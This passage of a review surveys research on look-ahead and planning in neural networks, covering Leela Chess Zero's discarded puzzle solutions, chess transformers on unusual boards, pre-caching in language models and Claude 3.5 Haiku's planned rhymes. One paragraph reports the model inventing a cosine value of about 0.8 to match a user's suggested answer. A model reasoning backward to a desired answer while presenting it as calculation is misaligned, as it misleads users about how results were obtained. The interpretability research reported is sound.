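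The most direct test so far used a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained to predict Stockfish's choice of move in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed every training position with pieces that can only come from promoting a pawn, such as a third queen or a second bishop on squares of the same colour. The network found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles containing such pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

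The network can therefore solve tactics with sets of pieces it has never seen. This rules out memorization of whole positions, but not recognition of local patterns, because a third queen elsewhere on the board may leave a familiar tactic intact. On stranger boards, where White had up to four rooks and 15 knights, 90.2% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were among its top ten. The network had lost most of its ability to choose between legal moves, which looks more like a failure of learned patterns than the result of a general search, although agreement with Stockfish can understate the quality of play when many moves win.

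Results from whole games were mixed. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play five weak settings of Stockfish. It finished third of the six players in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human opponents, like the network, rely on patterns and memorized openings and so lose a similar advantage in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates in both games.

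They also tested the network on Horde, a variant with a different goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network finished last against different settings of a Stockfish version adapted to variants, although it won 76 of its 500 games, 45 of them as Black. This poor play is weak evidence against look-ahead, because the network had learned to play for checkmate and its input did not include the new goal. Even perfect look-ahead could have led it towards the wrong outcome.

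Even a system known to search can play worse in unfamiliar positions, so such a decline is not enough to show that a network has no search procedure. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave Leela two seconds of search per position. Its average loss per move was 0.04 pawns in well-known opening positions and 0.54 in positions with randomly placed pieces. Leela's search depends on its network's learned judgements, which may be less reliable in random positions. Those positions may also be harder to play.

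By comparison, three generations of OpenAI's language models, up to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. Their legal moves were no better than random ones. Leela, with search, made no illegal moves.

These studies measured only how well the systems played. A sharper test would repeat the internal experiments on unfamiliar boards. Researchers could take puzzles that Leela solves, add unusual pieces that leave the winning line intact, and check whether the third move's square and the weight in L12H12 still matter. Those effects should persist if the network works out the line, but fade as the position becomes stranger if it recognizes the whole arrangement. The network might still recognize a broader pattern despite the extra pieces. For a more demanding test, researchers could withhold an entire tactic from training, as p.b. proposed, and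 then look for its later moves inside the network. No published study appears to have run either test on a chess network.

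## Leela Chess Zero: solutions found and then discarded

Most experiments on Leela described so far used puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network's failures. In many of these failures, the right move has the highest probability in an earlier layer, but another move overtakes it before the final output. They call these positions forgotten puzzles.

### Reading a move from every layer

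The method is the logit lens, first used on language models. An experimenter takes the residual stream, the running sum of what the layers add, after any layer and passes it straight to the policy output, which gives each move a raw score, or logit. The scores show which move the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

Leela complicates this because it rescales the sum after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues therefore zeroed everything the later layers would add but kept those layers' rescaling. A common alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate decoder for each layer, as *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes. Those decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between a middle layer and the output.

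In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by first capturing on f1 with the queen. The network instead retreats the queen to c8. The table gives the probability of each move after selected layers. The last column comes from a tournament with one player per layer, each of which always chose its layer's top move.

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Elo in whole games |
|---|---|---|---|
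| Input encoding | 0.5% | 0.1% | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 2268 |

The ratings suggest that the readings are meaningful, because playing strength increases with every layer. It rises quickly up to layer 5 and then slowly up to layer 10, and the last four layers add almost 1,200 points. These last layers also reorder the moves. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little correlation with the final ranking.

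In this puzzle, however, the last two layers replace a winning move with a losing one. The network's value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

### How common forgotten puzzles are

A correct move in an earlier layer does not by itself show that the network computed the solution. With so many layers, one may rank the correct move first by chance, and the early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. That is probably why the queen capture already ranks first after layer 0.

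To find cases where look-ahead was more likely, Sandmann and colleagues used the same weak-network filter as for their solved puzzles. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, given the correct moves before it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network failed on about 1,140, of which about 450 were forgotten, judging by the published figures.

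Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the winning line. In 45.6% of the puzzles, the line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

The filter could have produced this pattern, since Jenner and colleagues' results showed that it favours sacrifices. But the pattern also appears in the general set, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones contain sacrifices.

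### Look-ahead still operates

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The final output still gives the correct move some probability, so an intervention that disrupts look-ahead should lower that probability further.

As in solved puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, which faded after layer 11, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, much as Jenner and colleagues found in their puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, that weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 together. In the example, removing it cut the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

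On the forgotten puzzles, probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialized network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

These results show that look-ahead still influences the final output, but not that it ranked the correct move first at an earlier layer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues read the policy after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at that point and the patching test had detected look-ahead. Removing the weight in L12H12 moved the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while removing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. Removing both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4%.

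Look-ahead therefore helped produce the earlier solution in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the same information can take other routes through the network. In the remaining puzzles, the middle layers may have favoured the right move for simpler reasons. The objection that the network recognizes multi-move patterns applies as much to these puzzles as to solved ones.

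### A late preference for safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, and that layer's MLP then displaces it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves too strongly.

They measured this with the hand-written terms that Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, used to evaluate positions. One term scores the safety of the king, for example, and another the threats against the opponent's pieces. For each legal move m, they calculated the change Δc_m in a term c, then averaged the changes using the probabilities π_ℓ(m) that layer ℓ gives the moves:

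Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) Δc_m

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.20 pawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 0.50. The average effect is 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01 pawns, which is a very slight reduction in king safety.

Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is weak evidence on its own, because the late layers also play far better, and greater caution may be part of playing well.

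Sandmann and colleagues used steering as a causal test. For each term and layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the final output's preference for that term. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. They repeatedly split the general set in half, chose the steering strength on one half and measured the result on the other, to avoid choosing and testing a setting on the same puzzles.

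The best intervention, applied after layer 13, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Interventions along random directions had a much smaller effect. On the full general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the large forgotten set, which was not used to choose the setting.

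With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore discarded moves. It may simply make the network more aggressive, which would help on puzzles in general. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each Stockfish term distinguishes aggressive moves from the alternatives. Terms that did this better also tended to work better for steering, so a push towards aggressive moves explains part of the effect. But three of the four safety-related terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicted, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

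Steering at layer 2 gives more specific evidence that the last layer discards solutions. Steering the network towards exposing the enemy king at that layer recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. The probability of the correct move changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. The steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the last layer's effect, rather than by helping the earlier layers find the move.

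A better puzzle score may also come with weaker play in ordinary games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that training a newer Leela network further on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 Elo points. A preference for safe play could therefore be useful overall even if it makes the network fail some puzzles.

They also trained the network further through self-play without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy to 94.9% without weakening its play. The original network had ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. They conjecture that training on game results restores moves the last layer had demoted. This remains untested, and the 71% figure doesn't confirm it, because a move can rank second in the output without having ranked first in an earlier layer.

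### The check against the training target

Leela's policy is trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search gave these sacrifices few visits, training would have rewarded the network for discarding them. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data.

On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The training target would thus have favoured the solution almost every time. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was:

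| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the solution, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution, final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy loss against the target, layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy loss against the target, final output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the network rather than its training objective. The last layer increases the loss on forgotten puzzles, although it halves the loss on solved ones. Training lowers the average loss over positions from the training games, which probably never included these puzzle positions. A preference that lowers the loss in most positions can therefore survive training even if it raises the loss on these puzzles.

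The search succeeds because the value output rates most of the winning positions as wins once the correct move has been played. Its average estimate of the player's chance of winning is then 75.6%, up from 21.6% before the move. In solved puzzles, the estimate before the move averages 63.0%. Sandmann and colleagues found that the low estimate matches the moves the policy would play. Averaging the estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gave 23.0%.

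That agreement explains the low value, but the estimate is still wrong. The value output learned from the results of games played with search, and search almost always finds the right move in these puzzles, so an accurate estimate would be much higher. A middle layer favours the winning move, but the network's final assessment does not reflect the win.

In normal use, search corrects most of these errors. Leela found the solution to 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its search was limited to eight positions, and 97.8% when the limit was 800. When Sandmann and colleagues used the policy from layer 13 instead of the final layer, Leela found 75.3% with the eight-position limit. On puzzles Leela had already solved without search, the same change reduced its success rate from 100% to 76.7%.

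### Mechanisms and behaviour

Finding a mechanism in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. In the example, information about the third move reaches the first move's square and raises the probability of the queen capture, as the look-ahead account predicts. Someone who knew only about this mechanism would predict that the network plays the capture, but other parts of the network outweigh the mechanism. The third of the five claims set out earlier does not require a future move's influence to be decisive.

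Conversely, a wrong answer does not show that the network lacks the relevant computation. An earlier layer may have solved some of p.b.'s composed chess problems that Leela failed, but checking this would require reading the middle layers. *The Shape of Wisdom* cites a similar case in language models, a study in which false examples in the prompt override a correct internal answer at a critical layer.

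Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes but ran their causal tests on only one, so it is uncertain how widely the explanation applies. They do not know how the network implements the preference for safe play. They also relied on Stockfish's terms as proxies for whatever the network represents, and used them to score only the immediate effect of one move.

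Lin and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a newer Leela network. They studied the position where removing White's g2 pawn made the network find an immediate checkmate, and traced the effect to an internal feature that detects the player's own pawns. When they ablated this feature on g2 but left the pawn on the board, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gives defensive considerations too much weight.

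The ablation shows that the pawn's representation suppresses the mating move, but the defensive explanation is less certain. Lin and colleagues proposed that the pawn acts partly through a feature related to queen exchanges and whether the queen is protected. Steering against that feature raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the effect must come from something else.

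## Preparation for later words in ordinary text

A language model keeps its activations from one word to the next, whereas Leela carries nothing over between forward passes. When the model generates the tenth word of a sentence, its attention heads can use what it computed at the first nine. An early computation can therefore affect a much later word, and next-token training can strengthen that computation.

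### How later losses train earlier computation

In the earlier example "The capital of Texas is Austin", knowing the capital doesn't help a model predict "is" when it is at "Texas". At "is", it has to predict "Austin". An attention head there can read the activations at "Texas", and the loss on "Austin" will be lower if those activations already contain the name. Training computes how changing each activation that contributed to this loss would affect it, including the activations at "Texas", so it can teach the model to look up the capital at "Texas", before it needs the name.

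In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine express this by imagining that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the model's weights. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is the sum

Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the position where the computation happens, and those with j > i improve later predictions. There are no terms with j < i, because attention runs only backwards. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training adds all the terms together. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of term during the training of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and found that the gradient from present predictions was consistently larger than the gradient from later ones.

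The loss terms for later words train a model to prepare information that helps predict those words. Because no gradient passes through the choice of a word under teacher forcing, these terms do not train the model to choose words for their effect on later ones.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Activations at one position may help with later predictions for two reasons. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features that don't help its current prediction because they will help later ones, as in the Texas example. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help the current prediction also happen to help later ones. For instance, a model may identify the topic of a sentence to predict the next word, and can then reuse the topic at later positions even though it didn't compute it for that purpose.

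*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes another way a model can form features that don't help predict the next word. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training strengthened because it helped at other positions will also run at this one. A model might form a representation of Austin at "Texas" simply because the names of Texan cities sometimes come straight after that word. A feature that doesn't help predict the next word is therefore not proof of pre-caching.

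The pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses are both distinct from look-ahead. A model can pre-cache something unrelated to a future word, such as a calculation on the current input. Look-ahead can also count as breadcrumbs. A model that works out "accountant" in order to choose "an" benefits immediately, so the ordinary loss at that position is enough to train this behavior. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Wu and colleagues were concerned with representations that do not help the immediate prediction.

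### Training without the later terms

Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching with myopic training, which removes the terms with j > i from the gradient. The model still reads the activations at earlier positions, but training treats them as fixed, so the loss at one position cannot change how the model computes anything at an earlier one. The difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one is called the myopia gap. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

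They first tried a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. If zₙ is 0, it has to output xₙ. If zₙ is 1, it has to output the sum

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number is used only in later answers, and only if the coin comes up 1 at one of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer and adding up the previous ten in its second. Without that preparation, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

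The table gives the error of the two kinds of model, scaled so that it can be compared across values of p. A model that always outputs zero has a scaled error of 1.26.

| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance even when nine out of ten would go unused. Linear probes confirmed the mechanism. After the first layer, each position held the sine of its own number, and the sines of earlier numbers appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have calculated the sines themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

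Multiplication gave a similar result. When a model the size of GPT-2 multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, it was right 99% of the time after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. Predicting a padding zero takes no work, so a model can use those positions to prepare the answer. The padding helped the ordinary model, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

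### The gap on ordinary text

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average (geometric mean).

For comparison, a model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to the earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction without being trained to prepare for later positions.

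A small gap shows that a model doesn't need pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it, losing accuracy on present words and gaining about as much on later ones. Wu and colleagues tested this by training another model only to predict the next token, using past activations from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on present words to prepare for later ones.

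The small gap seems to come from preparation. On text from books, the myopic model did better at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse later on.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap widened with each increase in size. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

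The result for larger models is less certain because Wu and colleagues did not train them from scratch, which would have needed more data. They took finished Pythia models and trained each further in both ways. Myopic training had to reorganize any model that already relied on prepared features, and larger models may have needed more reorganization. Alternatively, some of the prepared features may have survived, which would make the measured gap too small. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

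### Reading later words from a single position

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to read later words directly from a model's activations, before Wu and colleagues asked why activations help with those words. They used the activations at one token after one layer of GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the activations at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also contain information about "York".

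Future Lens tested linear decoders and transplants, a form of activation patching. Each transplant inserted the activations from a single token into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, to check whether the model would continue as it had in the original text. The best results came from prompts optimized to bring out the later words. With these prompts, the predicted token two places ahead matched the model's own output in more than 48% of cases, while guessing that token from only the preceding word was right 20.1% of the time.

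That comparison matters because the transplant method also gives the model the intervening words, such as "New" when testing for "York". The transplanted activations therefore contain useful information beyond the previous word, but this may only be that the text is about a place in the United States, from which the model's remaining layers can compute "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model's confidence was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%.

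Linear decoders, which receive no intervening words, were less accurate. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a linear decoder to study how models choose between "a" and "an". In late layers, the activations from which the model chooses the article also predicted the word after it. Knowing that word immediately helps the model choose the article, so pre-caching is not needed to explain this result.

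*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models contain much information about later tokens, and describes further training that lets them output several tokens at once and so generate text faster. The trained models' success is weaker evidence about the original models, because the further training may have taught them some of the ability to predict later tokens.

### Decoding a whole response from the prompt

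Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about whole responses. They recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained small probes to predict six attributes of the response:

- its length and the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
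- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the truth

The study used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with their base models. The probes predicted all six attributes better than chance. They still worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset, so they had not merely learned patterns specific to one dataset. Predictions of length and reasoning steps were much better for the chat models than for the base models. Within each of the four model families compared by size, larger models gave better results.

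Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning of the response. Most of the attributes have a simpler explanation, because the prompt itself contains clues. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. As with the model that counts in twos, the probe itself could compute the attributes from these clues. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which also decodes the remaining length of an output, compares its probes with simple baselines, such as always guessing the median length, because a low error might otherwise reflect only the typical lengths in the dataset.

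Dong and colleagues also followed two of the attributes while the model wrote. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first forms an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip could instead mean that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing.

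Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal task by activation patching, which changed the animal in fewer than 30% of cases. They also noticed that the words before the animal were usually generic. In one story "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and "small" and "curious" would suit many animals. Nothing else in the sentence is specific to a fox, so there is no sign of backward planning either.

The patch covered only the prompt's last token. It would not have removed a choice of animal stored at an earlier token, so the experiment does not prove that the model had yet to choose. But a model that picks the animal only when it reaches the word for it, using clues in the prompt, would give the same results. Hanna and Ameisen did not test the other five attributes.

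### Distance depends on the task

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks that need different amounts of preparation. To avoid training a probe for each future word, the researchers compressed all the model's activations on the prompt into one of 256 codes, and the final activations that produced each later token into one of 64. They then estimated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

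One set of models learned to continue strings from an artificial grammar in which nearby tokens largely determine what can follow. The internal representation of the prompt contained the most information about the first token the model produced. It contained about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later, and the decline was just as fast in a model more than twice the size.

Another set of models learned to find paths through graphs. The prompt's code stayed highly informative about nodes along the whole path. On short paths, which had two intermediate nodes, it was more informative about the second than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did on trees. Training models to predict several tokens at once made little difference to these patterns.

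High mutual information between a model's activations on the prompt and its later choices does not establish that the model computed the later tokens in advance. The prompt determines which paths are correct, and the model can read the prompt again at every step. A network that worked out each node only when it had to output it could therefore also show high mutual information. The paper presents the measure as useful for comparing distances within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

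Each graph also had two correct paths. In the cases the model solved, its activations on the prompt contained more information about the correct path it did not take than about a decoy path that led elsewhere. With ordinary training, the ratio between the two was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. The models found 92% of the short paths and 60% of the long ones.

This suggests that the network distinguishes routes that reach the goal from routes that don't, including routes it never writes. It doesn't establish that the network searches, because the measurement doesn't show that it compares the two correct paths. Working backwards from the goal could produce the same ratio without any comparison, since it would reach nodes on both correct paths and none on the decoy.

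In their one experiment on natural text, they measured which activations are most informative about the next token. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, these were the activations in the last layers and at the most recent 16 tokens. This result gives little information about how far ahead the model prepares.

### How far ahead ordinary text can be read

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured this distance directly as a control for experiments on rhyme. They had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of general text, then trained linear probes on each layer to predict the word the model would write some number of tokens later. They counted a probe as correct if that word was among its top five predictions.

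Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probe did no better in any layer than guessing the most frequent words. The test used about 21,000 tokens, so chance variation could hide only a small effect. The same kind of probe did far better on rhyme words at about the same distance, so the method can detect information about a word that far ahead when the text constrains it.

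The control leaves open the possibility that the models contain some information about text eight tokens away. Ma and Rui trained their probes on only 1,000 passages, and the probes had to identify the exact word from more than 120,000 possible tokens. A model may encode roughly what it will write about without encoding the exact wording. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, looked for this broader information about coming paragraphs. They decoded as much of it from small models as five or more tokens of the future text would provide.

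In ordinary text, exact words can be decoded a few tokens ahead, and less specific information somewhat further ahead. Much less of this has causal support. The transplants in *Future Lens* affect later words, but optimized prompts and the words in between contribute to the effect. For attributes of whole responses, the evidence is correlational, and the one attribute that Hanna and Ameisen tested for a causal effect did not show one. Myopic training experiments show that preparation affects predictions, though only slightly in GPT-2. They do not show whether the prepared features represent future words.

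A small average gap can also result from a strong effect on a few words. The gap of 0.12 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from an extra loss of 2.4 on one token in twenty, which would cut the probability of those tokens to about a tenth. Most words in ordinary prose need little preparation, and the ones that need it, such as the last word of a rhyming line, are too rare to change the average much.

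## Claude 3.5 Haiku and the planned rhyme

The last word of a rhyming line has to match the sound of an earlier line and make sense in its own. If a model doesn't account for the rhyme until the end of the line, there may be no rhyming word that fits what it has already written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this problem. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, released this small commercial model in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

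Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected two separate paths to meet at the last word, one promoting words that made sense and the other promoting words that rhymed.

### Features and attribution graphs

The neurons in a language model's MLPs are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of every MLP using a much larger set of units called features. Training penalizes both reproduction errors and using many features at once, so only around a hundred are active at each token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute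 to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, hence "cross-layer". The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt raise or lower one another and lead to one output word. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to that feature's input. The sum of these contributions determines whether the second feature becomes active. Researchers can therefore trace back from the output word to the features that promoted it, and to what promoted those. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they keep only the most influential parts and group similar features by hand.

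The contributions add up this neatly only because the method treats the model's attention weights on that prompt as fixed. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention heads moved it. It also includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and these have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

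### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graphs for the couplet suggest the following steps:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. These rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
3. After the model has written "His hunger was", the "rabbit" features promote features that usually precede comparisons, and these make "like" more probable.
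4. After "like a starving", the "rabbit" features at the line break promote other features that make the model output "rabbit".

The features for the planned words seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads those words. Only their position and their effects show that they are plans.

### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues first tested the effect on the last word alone, keeping the line fixed up to "starving". Without an intervention, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" rose to 95%. When they suppressed the features for both words, the probability spread over words such as "rat", "bandit" and "savage". They also changed the rhyme itself by replacing the features for the "it" sound with features for an "ee" sound, which led to endings such as "chimpanzee" and "flea".

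They then let the model write the whole second line, sampling 500 lines for each intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these shares for the most common last words:

| Intervention at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
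| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Replace the "it" sound with "ee" | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The "green" feature came from another poem, where "green" was a planned word. Injecting it changed the earlier words of the line as well as the last one. One new line, "freeing it from the garden's green", leads naturally to its last word.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the line break. If the injection simply made the model more likely to say "green", it should also have worked at later tokens, including those just before the last word.

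The interventions were much stronger than ordinary ablation, which sets a feature to zero. To suppress a feature, the researchers typically set it to minus ten times its normal activation, pushing the model away from the word. The results therefore show that the features can control the ending, but may overstate how much the model normally depends on them.

To test the method more widely, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some lines clearly prepare for the word. After a first line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" injection produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where the word seems merely added on. One line published as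 a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature appears to represent the animal as well as the word.

### Forward and backward planning

The location test and the injections are good evidence of forward planning, because the candidate features are active before the line begins and changing them at that point changes how the line ends.

The most direct evidence of backward planning comes from a single line. When Lindsey and colleagues kept "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", dropping the comparison that led to "rabbit" as well as the word itself. The 25 poems suggest that the effect is more general, though their lines vary in how well they lead up to the injected word.

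The same paper shows the model working backwards in arithmetic. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and says the answer should be 4. The model cannot calculate the cosine directly, but writes that it is about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. The attribution graph traces the digit 8 to the user's answer and the coming multiplication, and suppressing the features for either moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's cosine changed to fit it. The target here is already in the prompt, like the goal in the path-finding task, whereas in the rhyme the model has to find "rabbit" itself.

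The model also has two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as the model considering alternatives, which would bring it close to search, the fourth of the five claims set out earlier. The rise of "habit" from 19% to 95% adds little support for that interpretation, because removing "rabbit" would leave nearly all of the probability to "habit" even if the two candidates never interacted.

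In the whole-line experiment, suppressing "rabbit" lowered the share of lines ending in "habit" from 34% to 26% and raised the share ending in "it". If "rabbit" and "habit" were competing for the same place, one would expect "habit" to become more common, although such strong suppression of "rabbit" may also have weakened a word that sounds so similar. There is also no evidence that the model checks whether a good line could end in each candidate. The strength of each feature may reflect only how well the word fits the sound and the topic.

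Lindsey and colleagues note that a fixed set of features, one for each possible word, could not represent more complex plans. They suggest that features may combine to represent such plans, but do not know how.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

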